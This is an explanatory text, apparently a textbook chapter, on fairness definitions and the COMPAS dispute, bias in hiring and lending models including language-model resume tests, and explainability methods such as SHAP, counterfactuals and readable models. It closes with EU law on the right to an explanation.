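The moral idea behind demographic parity is that groups deserve equal shares of opportunities, and that a gap between them probably reflects past injustice. This idea suits jobs and university places better than medicine. Sepsis is more common among older patients, so a hospital that raised alerts for equal shares of young and old patients would either miss older patients with sepsis or overwhelm its staff with false alarms about younger ones.

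Equal error rates compare people whose true situation is the same. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the property whom the system flags anyway, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the property whom it misses:

FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)  FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1)

Equalised odds requires a system's false positive and false negative rates to be the same across groups. For example, innocent people should face the same risk of false accusation whatever their group. But a developer can meet this requirement by making the system worse. If an X-ray tool misses 5 per cent of urgent images for men and 15 per cent for women, the developer could equalise the false negative rates by making it miss 15 per cent for men too, which would not help any woman.

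Equal predictive value requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be the same in each group. PPV is the share of flagged people who really have the property, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1). Calibration is the related requirement that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the property. A flag or score then means the same thing for every group. But a bank could satisfy calibration by using the average default rate of each loan applicant's district as their score and ignoring their income, provided that both groups default equally often within each district. Reliable borrowers in poor districts would be rated as riskier than they are, and if one group lives mostly in those districts, it would bear most of these mistakes.

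Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. It compares pairs of people:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here f is a person's probability of selection, and d measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. If d is 0.05 for two job applicants, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 5 percentage points. This expresses the principle of treating like cases alike, but whether the outcome is fair depends on how d is defined. An employer that measures similarity by exam marks alone will rate a student who had private tutors above one who worked nights and scored slightly lower.

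### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between these definitions concerns COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. It counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk. These figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

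| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but rated higher risk (FPR) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but rated low risk (FNR) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk, and reoffended (PPV) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe responded by citing the third, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated by race.

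Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, doesn't remove the difference. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the current charge.

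*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building ProPublica's dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

In the same data, 47.5 per cent of the women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men, so the same rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Ignoring a person's group can therefore be unfair to that group.

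### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a system with equal predictive values can't also have equal error rates. The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that has the property. As shares of the whole group:

- People the system flags correctly: p × (1 − FNR)
- People the system flags wrongly: (1 − p) × FPR

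The PPV is the correct flags divided by all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. This gives:

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) produces Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

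A system might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50 per cent. The system correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend and, because only 60 per cent of its flags are correct, wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who won't, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, the base rate is 30 per cent. The system correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who won't, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent.

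This gap in errors could have arisen without anyone building prejudice into the model. In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable as long as the ratings were equally reliable for both groups.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out perfect equality on all three measures when base rates differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly, but the gaps can be small. With base rates of 32 and 30 per cent, the false positive rates in the example would be about 19 and 17 per cent.

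Even when base rates differ widely, giving up a little equality on one measure can bring groups much closer on another. If the base rates stay at 50 and 30 per cent and the false negative rate at 0.4, but the predictive values are 65 and 55 per cent, the false positive rates become about 32 and 21 per cent, and the gap between them falls from 23 points to 11. Requiring exact equality on both measures can greatly increase false negatives. Chouldechova shows that if COMPAS kept predictive values equal and gave Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, it would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend.

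The base rates are also open to challenge. Researchers can't observe reoffending, only arrests and charges, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If 40 per cent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 75 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group and 50 per cent in the second, the records will show base rates of 30 and 20 per cent. A model calibrated to those records will rate the first group as more likely to reoffend, and testing it on the same records won't reveal the error.

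A base rate can also be accurate and still result from injustice. If employers have long refused to hire members of a group, that group may really repay fewer loans. A lending model with equal predictive value would carry that disadvantage into loan decisions, so some people reject equal predictive value as a measure of fairness in such cases.

It seems more sensible to choose a definition of fairness by how a flag affects people than to look for one that is always right. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS rates as higher risk. By Chouldechova's calculation, the average extra penalty for people who would not have reoffended differs between groups by 12 months times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is about two and a half months more for Black defendants. If a flag instead brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme,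 a false positive does much less harm, and the people the system misses are harmed most.

### Three places to intervene

Engineers can try to reduce a gap in the data, during training or when they set the decision threshold.

Engineers can make the data fairer by collecting more examples of a neglected group, correcting bad labels or giving some examples more weight. Suppose a company's records cover 100 men, of whom it hired 50, and 100 women, of whom it hired 20. One common method weights each example by the share you would expect if sex and hiring were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Hired women make up 10 per cent of the records, but the expected share is 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5 per cent, so each hired woman counts 1.75 times. After weighting, the hiring rate is 35 per cent for both sexes. This method treats the whole difference in hiring rates as unfair. If some of it came from real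 differences in qualifications, the model will learn something false from the weighted data. Weighting also cannot fix a badly chosen target, such as health-care costs used as a measure of illness.

During training, engineers can add a penalty for unequal treatment to the formula that the model minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ usually narrows the gap but makes the predictions worse, so someone has to choose its value. The method also requires control over training, which an employer that buys its software doesn't have.

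Changing the threshold is cheaper because it leaves the model alone. Suppose a bank's model sorts applicants into three bands. In both groups, 90 per cent of the top band would repay a loan, 60 per cent of the middle band and 20 per cent of the bottom band:

| Band | Group A applicants (would repay) | Group B applicants (would repay) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 60 (54) | 20 (18) |
| Middle | 20 (12) | 30 (18) |
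| Bottom | 20 (4) | 50 (10) |
| Total | 100 (70) | 100 (46) |

If the bank lends only to the top band, it accepts 77 per cent of the reliable applicants in group A (54 of 70) but only 39 per cent of those in group B (18 of 46). If it also lends to the middle band in group B only, it accepts 78 per cent of that group's reliable applicants, nearly the same share as in group A.

This causes 12 more of the bank's loans to go bad. Accepted applicants also no longer repay at the same rate in both groups, since 90 per cent would repay in group A but only 72 per cent in group B. The bank rejects 20 people in group A who are as likely to repay as the group B applicants it accepts from the same band, and those rejected could reasonably complain of discrimination. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race or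 sex.

The bank could instead accept everyone in the middle band, regardless of group. It would then accept 94 per cent of reliable applicants in group A and 78 per cent in group B. This would narrow the gap from 38 points to 16, but the bank would make 50 extra loans, of which 20 would go bad.

### The four-fifths rule

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. In a disparate-impact case about employment, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that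 the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

A rough test for the first step is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

The four-fifths rule is easy to apply but can mislead. If an employer accepts 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 60 per cent, which fails, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and acceptance rates of 50 per cent for men and 42 per cent for women, the ratio is 84 per cent, which passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The ratio also depends on whether the employer counts acceptances or rejections. A tool that rejects 2 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women rejects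 women twice as often, yet the ratio of acceptance rates is 98 per cent.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects much of disparate-impact liability. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, explains that the order makes it hard for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, to act against technology that discriminates unintentionally. The EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritizes disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

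The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. It held that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related" and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

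The opinion's main argument is that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to discriminate on purpose. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had illegally discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders reply that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only one justice signed, and leaves out how the majority reconciled claims of intentional discrimination with claims of disparate impact.

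The worry about quotas is justified when an employer changes results after seeing who passed, but it is weaker when a developer compares several models before anyone applies. Equally accurate models can behave differently, so the developer may be able to choose one with a smaller gap between groups and apply it to everyone. But rejected applicants can rarely prove that such an alternative exists, because they would need the supplier's model and data.

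NT Lakis reports that the federal government's personnel office has since removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which large employers list their workers by race and sex, arguing that the burden outweighs the benefit.

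The statute remains in force despite these changes. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that workers and state agencies can still sue, and that without the guidelines employers lose an accepted method of defending their tests. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, calls traditional civil rights law one of the few tools for holding employers to account for automated hiring. She chaired the EEOC under the previous administration, so she is defending her own policy, but she is right that Congress has passed nothing to replace it. The practical loss is in investigation, because an agency could look for patterns across thousands of applicants that no single rejected applicant can see.

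States have not been a dependable substitute. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.

### What changes with language models

All the definitions so far require decisions that someone can count. But a language model may summarise a CV, draft a reference or advise an applicant on what salary to ask for. It could describe a woman as "helpful" and a man with the same record as "brilliant", and selection rates would not reveal the difference. People also use the same model for thousands of purposes, so finding that it is fair in one does little to show that it is fair in the others.

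Testers usually deal with this by asking the model for a decision. They give it two CVs that are identical except for the name, ask whether to interview each candidate, and compare the answers. Economists developed this method to study human employers. In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that CVs with typically white names got about 50 per cent more replies than the same CVs with typically Black names.

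Two studies of chat models from 2023 found that a simple instruction not to discriminate almost removed differences by race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated both set-ups, one with short invented scenarios and the other with real CVs from IT workers, and got similar results. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Every prompt still contained one of four warnings against bias.

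Language models choosing which job candidates to interview showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Adding text from Meta's careers page widened the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the employer wanted only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

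Other experiments have found the opposite. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11 per cent. A large study that Karvonen and Marks cite found gaps of only 1 to 2 per cent.

Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. A matching model compares texts and receives no instructions, while companies train chat models not to discriminate, and that training may overcorrect. Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's text to test whether it caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size, so the cause remains unknown. Selectivity may matter too. A small preference changes few results if a model accepts nearly everyone, but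 it can change more under a strict limit, which leaves many candidates near the borderline.

These experiments don't measure what happens to real applicants. Karvonen and Marks used no detailed job descriptions, compared only Black with white and male with female candidates, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Even if the figures no longer hold for newer models, an employer still needs to test the exact prompt it uses, with its own job adverts and pass rate, and test again when any of them changes.

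Removing names from CVs would not be enough to prevent bias. When the researchers used anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black university or a mostly white one, the models favoured the CVs that mentioned the historically Black university. The largest gap across these tests and the selective tests on open models was 7.6 points.

Karvonen and Marks also tried a repair inside the model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these lists for texts about Black and white people and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for sex. While the model runs, the repair moves every list to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

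v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The repair moves every candidate's text to the midpoint along the race direction. If a text measures 5 and the midpoint is 2, the repair subtracts 3. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, usually below 1, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The repair requires access to the model's internals, so most employers that rent a model over the internet could not do it themselves.

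### Fair components in unfair institutions

Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019 that fairness researchers usually study only a model's inputs and outputs, while people experience the decisions of a court or an employer, which can still be unfair when the model is fair. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the "framing trap". They also warn that a tool designed for one setting may be unfair in another.

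Suppose a hiring tool recommends half of the men and half of the women, and so passes the test of equal selection rates. If recruiters then invite 80 per cent of the recommended men but 60 per cent of the recommended women, 40 per cent of all the men and 30 per cent of all the women get interviews, so the women's interview rate is 75 per cent of the men's. Alex Albright, an economist, found a similar pattern in Kentucky courts, where judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

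Testing the model is still useful, since a biased tool would make those recruiters' decisions worse. But the objection means that deployers should also measure final outcomes and ask whether the decision should exist in its present form. A court, for example, might achieve more by reminding defendants of their hearing dates than by predicting more fairly who will miss a hearing.

Few organisations write down their fairness requirements in a form they can check. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, analysed 65 industry articles and reports and found that definitions and practices varied widely. They call for explicit, verifiable fairness requirements. One for a hiring tool might read: "Among applicants whom a recruiter judges qualified, the share of women who get an interview is at least 95 per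 cent of the share of men, measured every quarter." People may disagree about the 95 per cent threshold, but they can check whether the tool meets it.

### Sensitive data

To check whether a hiring system meets a fairness requirement for men and women, the employer has to know each applicant's sex. Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which many companies avoid collecting for fear of misusing or leaking it. European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, so it can prevent a company from finding out whether it discriminates.

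The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, while keeping the test of strict necessity. The organisation must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception does not oblige anyone to provide sensitive data, and people who fear discrimination may have good reason to refuse.

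Companies that don't collect demographic data sometimes infer it, for example by guessing race from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses can make disparities look smaller. Suppose an employer accepts 50 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another of equal size, a ratio of 70 per cent, and the guesses put a random fifth of each group in the other. The measured rates will be 47 and 38 per cent, a ratio of 81 per cent, so an employer that fails the four-fifths rule (a minimum ratio of 80 per cent) would appear to pass it. It is better for applicants to give the information voluntarily to a separate body that reports only totals to the employer, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

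## Explainability

An employer can show that it interviews equal shares of men and women without being able to tell one rejected applicant why the software ranked her low. Explainability asks for that reason. Researchers use the word "explanation" for three different things:

- A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a score card that adds points for age and earlier arrests. It needs no separate explanation.
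- A post-hoc explanation is an account of one output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a list of the facts that counted most against a loan applicant.
- A mechanistic account describes the steps inside the model, such as which parts of a neural network respond to a place name and what they cause other parts to do.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman because of her postcode, but the bank's letter blames her short credit history. She may believe the letter and spend two years building a credit history that makes no difference. She can't detect the error from the letter alone. Someone has to rerun the model with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes.

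### Shapley values

Shapley values are a common form of post-hoc explanation. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to learned models in a method called SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, or features, and the winnings are its score.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.6. An applicant with a low income and high debts scores 0.8. To see how much each feature contributed, the bank replaces one or both with an average applicant's value and runs the model again:

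| Which of her own values the model gets | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.5 |
| Debt only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The contribution of income depends on the order in which the bank adds the features. Added first, income raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5. Added after debt, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8. The Shapley value is the average over all orders. In general, for feature i out of n features:

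φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the model gets the applicant's own values only for the features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half:

- Income: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4
- Debt: ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2

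The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between her score and the average applicant's. Shapley proved that this is the only method that always divides the full difference among the features, gives equal credit to features with equal effects, gives no credit to features with no effect, and, when two scores are added together, adds each feature's credits for the two scores.

These properties don't make the division informative. Her low income alone adds 0.3 and her high debt alone adds 0.1. The other 0.2 appears only when the two occur together, and the formula gives each feature half of it. She can't see this from the result, or how much lower her debts would have to be. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

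### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that an explanation should state the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different decision. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again.

If the loan applicant had the same income but average debts, she would score 0.5 and get the loan. Suppose she owes £9,000, the average is £4,000, and her score rises evenly as her debt falls from the first figure to the second. She would then get the loan with debts of about £5,650, so the bank could tell her, "If you had owed £3,350 less, we would have approved your loan."

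Software finds such a change by searching for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new score, f(x′), is from the score the applicant needs, y′. The second measures how far the altered data are from her real data, x. The weight λ starts low and rises until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The bank can give this explanation without revealing its model, and the applicant learns something she can act on. But she would also have scored 0.3 with an average income and her own debts, so "If you had earned more" is also true. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the bank compares a pound of debt with a pound of income. Applicants may also differ in whether they find it easier to pay off debt or change jobs. A bank could also give a harmless counterfactual about debt and omit an equally true but embarrassing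 one about age.

### Different methods, different answers

Two methods can explain the same output differently even when both are correctly applied. One simple method removes each feature in turn from the complete data and measures how far the score falls. For the loan, that gives 0.5 for income and 0.3 for debt. Another adds each feature alone to the average applicant's data, which gives 0.3 for income and 0.1 for debt. Income therefore counts three times as much as debt by the second method, but less than twice as much by the first. With more features, the methods can also rank different features as most important.

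In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often picked different features as the most important. Practitioners who faced conflicting explanations tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Many had little training to do better, a gap that Deng and colleagues report across the industry.

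Developers can also make explanations mislead on purpose, so an auditor should not accept one from the developer without testing it.

### The case for readable models

Some researchers would give up post-hoc explanation altogether for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for using interpretable models instead, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

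Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, the organisation could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it can't tell which. This is a strong objection to methods that imitate a complicated model with a simple one. It has less force against counterfactuals, which identify only a change to the input that would have altered the result. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by making that change.

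An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. A model that uses age and criminal record will produce scores that correlate with race. A simple model built to imitate it might then attribute a man's high-risk score to his being Black, although the original never used race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake in its analysis of the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the scores and treated the result as evidence of how COMPAS worked. The criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which doesn't depend on how the software works internally.

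Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. Rudin shows saliency maps for one photograph of a husky, first as evidence for the label "husky" and then for the label "flute". The maps look almost the same, so they don't explain how the network used the highlighted parts to support either label.

Her other objections concern the people who use the model. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already includes it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of defendants (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will have at least one error in their data. This is an argument for short questionnaires, since a readable model with 130 inputs would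 be just as prone to typing errors.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

All this would matter less if readable models made many more mistakes. Rudin denies that they usually do, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something, such as age or income. Her main example is a model that a computer learned from the same Florida data that ProPublica used:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
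2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, even one with a clean record, and can object to that. But matching COMPAS is not a demanding standard, because in ProPublica's figures COMPAS was right about only 65 per cent of Black and white defendants.

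Credit scoring offers better evidence that readable models can match black boxes. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. On an earlier project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

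Readable models have exposed dangerous errors in medicine too. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed that care. The researchers could see the rule in the model and remove it.

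Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate models can be readable. When many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple, and developers can choose one of those. D'Amour and colleagues considered the same variety a danger, because models with equal scores can behave differently in use. Rudin presents her argument as a likely explanation, not a proof, and it does not guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists for any particular task.

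Finding the simple model can be hard. The software behind the arrest rules minimises this sum:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but the software found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Building a readable model also takes experts who understand the subject, and many organisations don't have them.

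The evidence is much weaker for images, sound and text. Rudin points to networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of training pictures. These networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. A person can see which parts the network compared, but the network's measure of similarity is learned and hard to interpret. No list of rules can do what a general-purpose language model does.

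Rudin would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The milder rule seems the better place to start, because it would show how much accuracy a bank or court would lose in each case by switching to an interpretable model.

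### Validation or reasons

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that post-hoc explanations can't assure a doctor that a model is right about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model reacted to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant. People tend to assume that it used what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation, including tests in other hospitals. Doctors prescribe some drugs on this basis, such as lithium, which works in trials although nobody fully understands how.

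They still consider explanations useful for developing and auditing models. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. The sickest patients tend to have portable X-rays, so the word indicates how sick a patient may be without showing any disease. Rudin thinks that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

Validation is less useful to someone who wants to contest a decision, because it measures performance over many people. If a bank refuses an applicant after recording her only loan twice, knowing that the model is right 92 per cent of the time won't help her find the error, but knowing that high debt caused the refusal might. Patients in an X-ray queue care mostly about whether the tool works, so validation should come first there. People seeking credit, jobs or benefits also need a reason, which has to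 be faithful to how the model made the decision or they will contest the wrong thing.

### Experiments with users

Explanations do not always help people notice when a model is wrong, though their supporters often claim that they do. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this claim in experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw a readable model with its full formula, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow good advice more closely, and seeing the formula made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. This result counts against Rudin's expectation that readable models make errors easier to find.

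In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A good model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and adding explanations, in the form of maps of the relevant parts of the X-ray, brought the total gain to 4.4 points. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients over a certain age. These models' predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, yet most clinicians did not correct for the models' errors.

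Explanations from language models have not clearly done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar for people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower for people who read explanations written to persuade. The comparison was exploratory, and a few of the 24 may have been lucky. Still, the result gives companies no reason to make explanations more persuasive.

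Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2024. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Later research has not overturned these findings. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a November 2026 study of parole decisions, notes that many recent experiments still find human–AI teams doing worse than the AI alone. The study did find that fairness explanations made decisions fairer, an outcome most of this research does not measure.

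Many participants in these experiments were paid volunteers doing short, unfamiliar tasks, and staff who use a system every day might learn to read its explanations better. The results also provide little evidence on whether an explanation helps a refused applicant to appeal. They are, however, evidence against a deployer relying on on-screen explanations as protection against a bad model.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

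In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires a firm to tell someone whose credit it has assessed automatically. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

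The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can give her point of view and contest the decision. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is short and clear. The firm can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The Court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result may be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

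Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether European law required explanations to be faithful. The words "actually applied" largely settle this, since a plausible account of a different procedure would not qualify. To test the explanation in the Austrian case, an expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule. A short explanation is easier to use, but it is harder to tell whether it is false.

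A company that claims its method is a trade secret must still show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court extended the rule by treating a company's credit score as such a decision when a separate lender "draws strongly" on it. The right may not cover a decision in which a person really weighs the score against other evidence.

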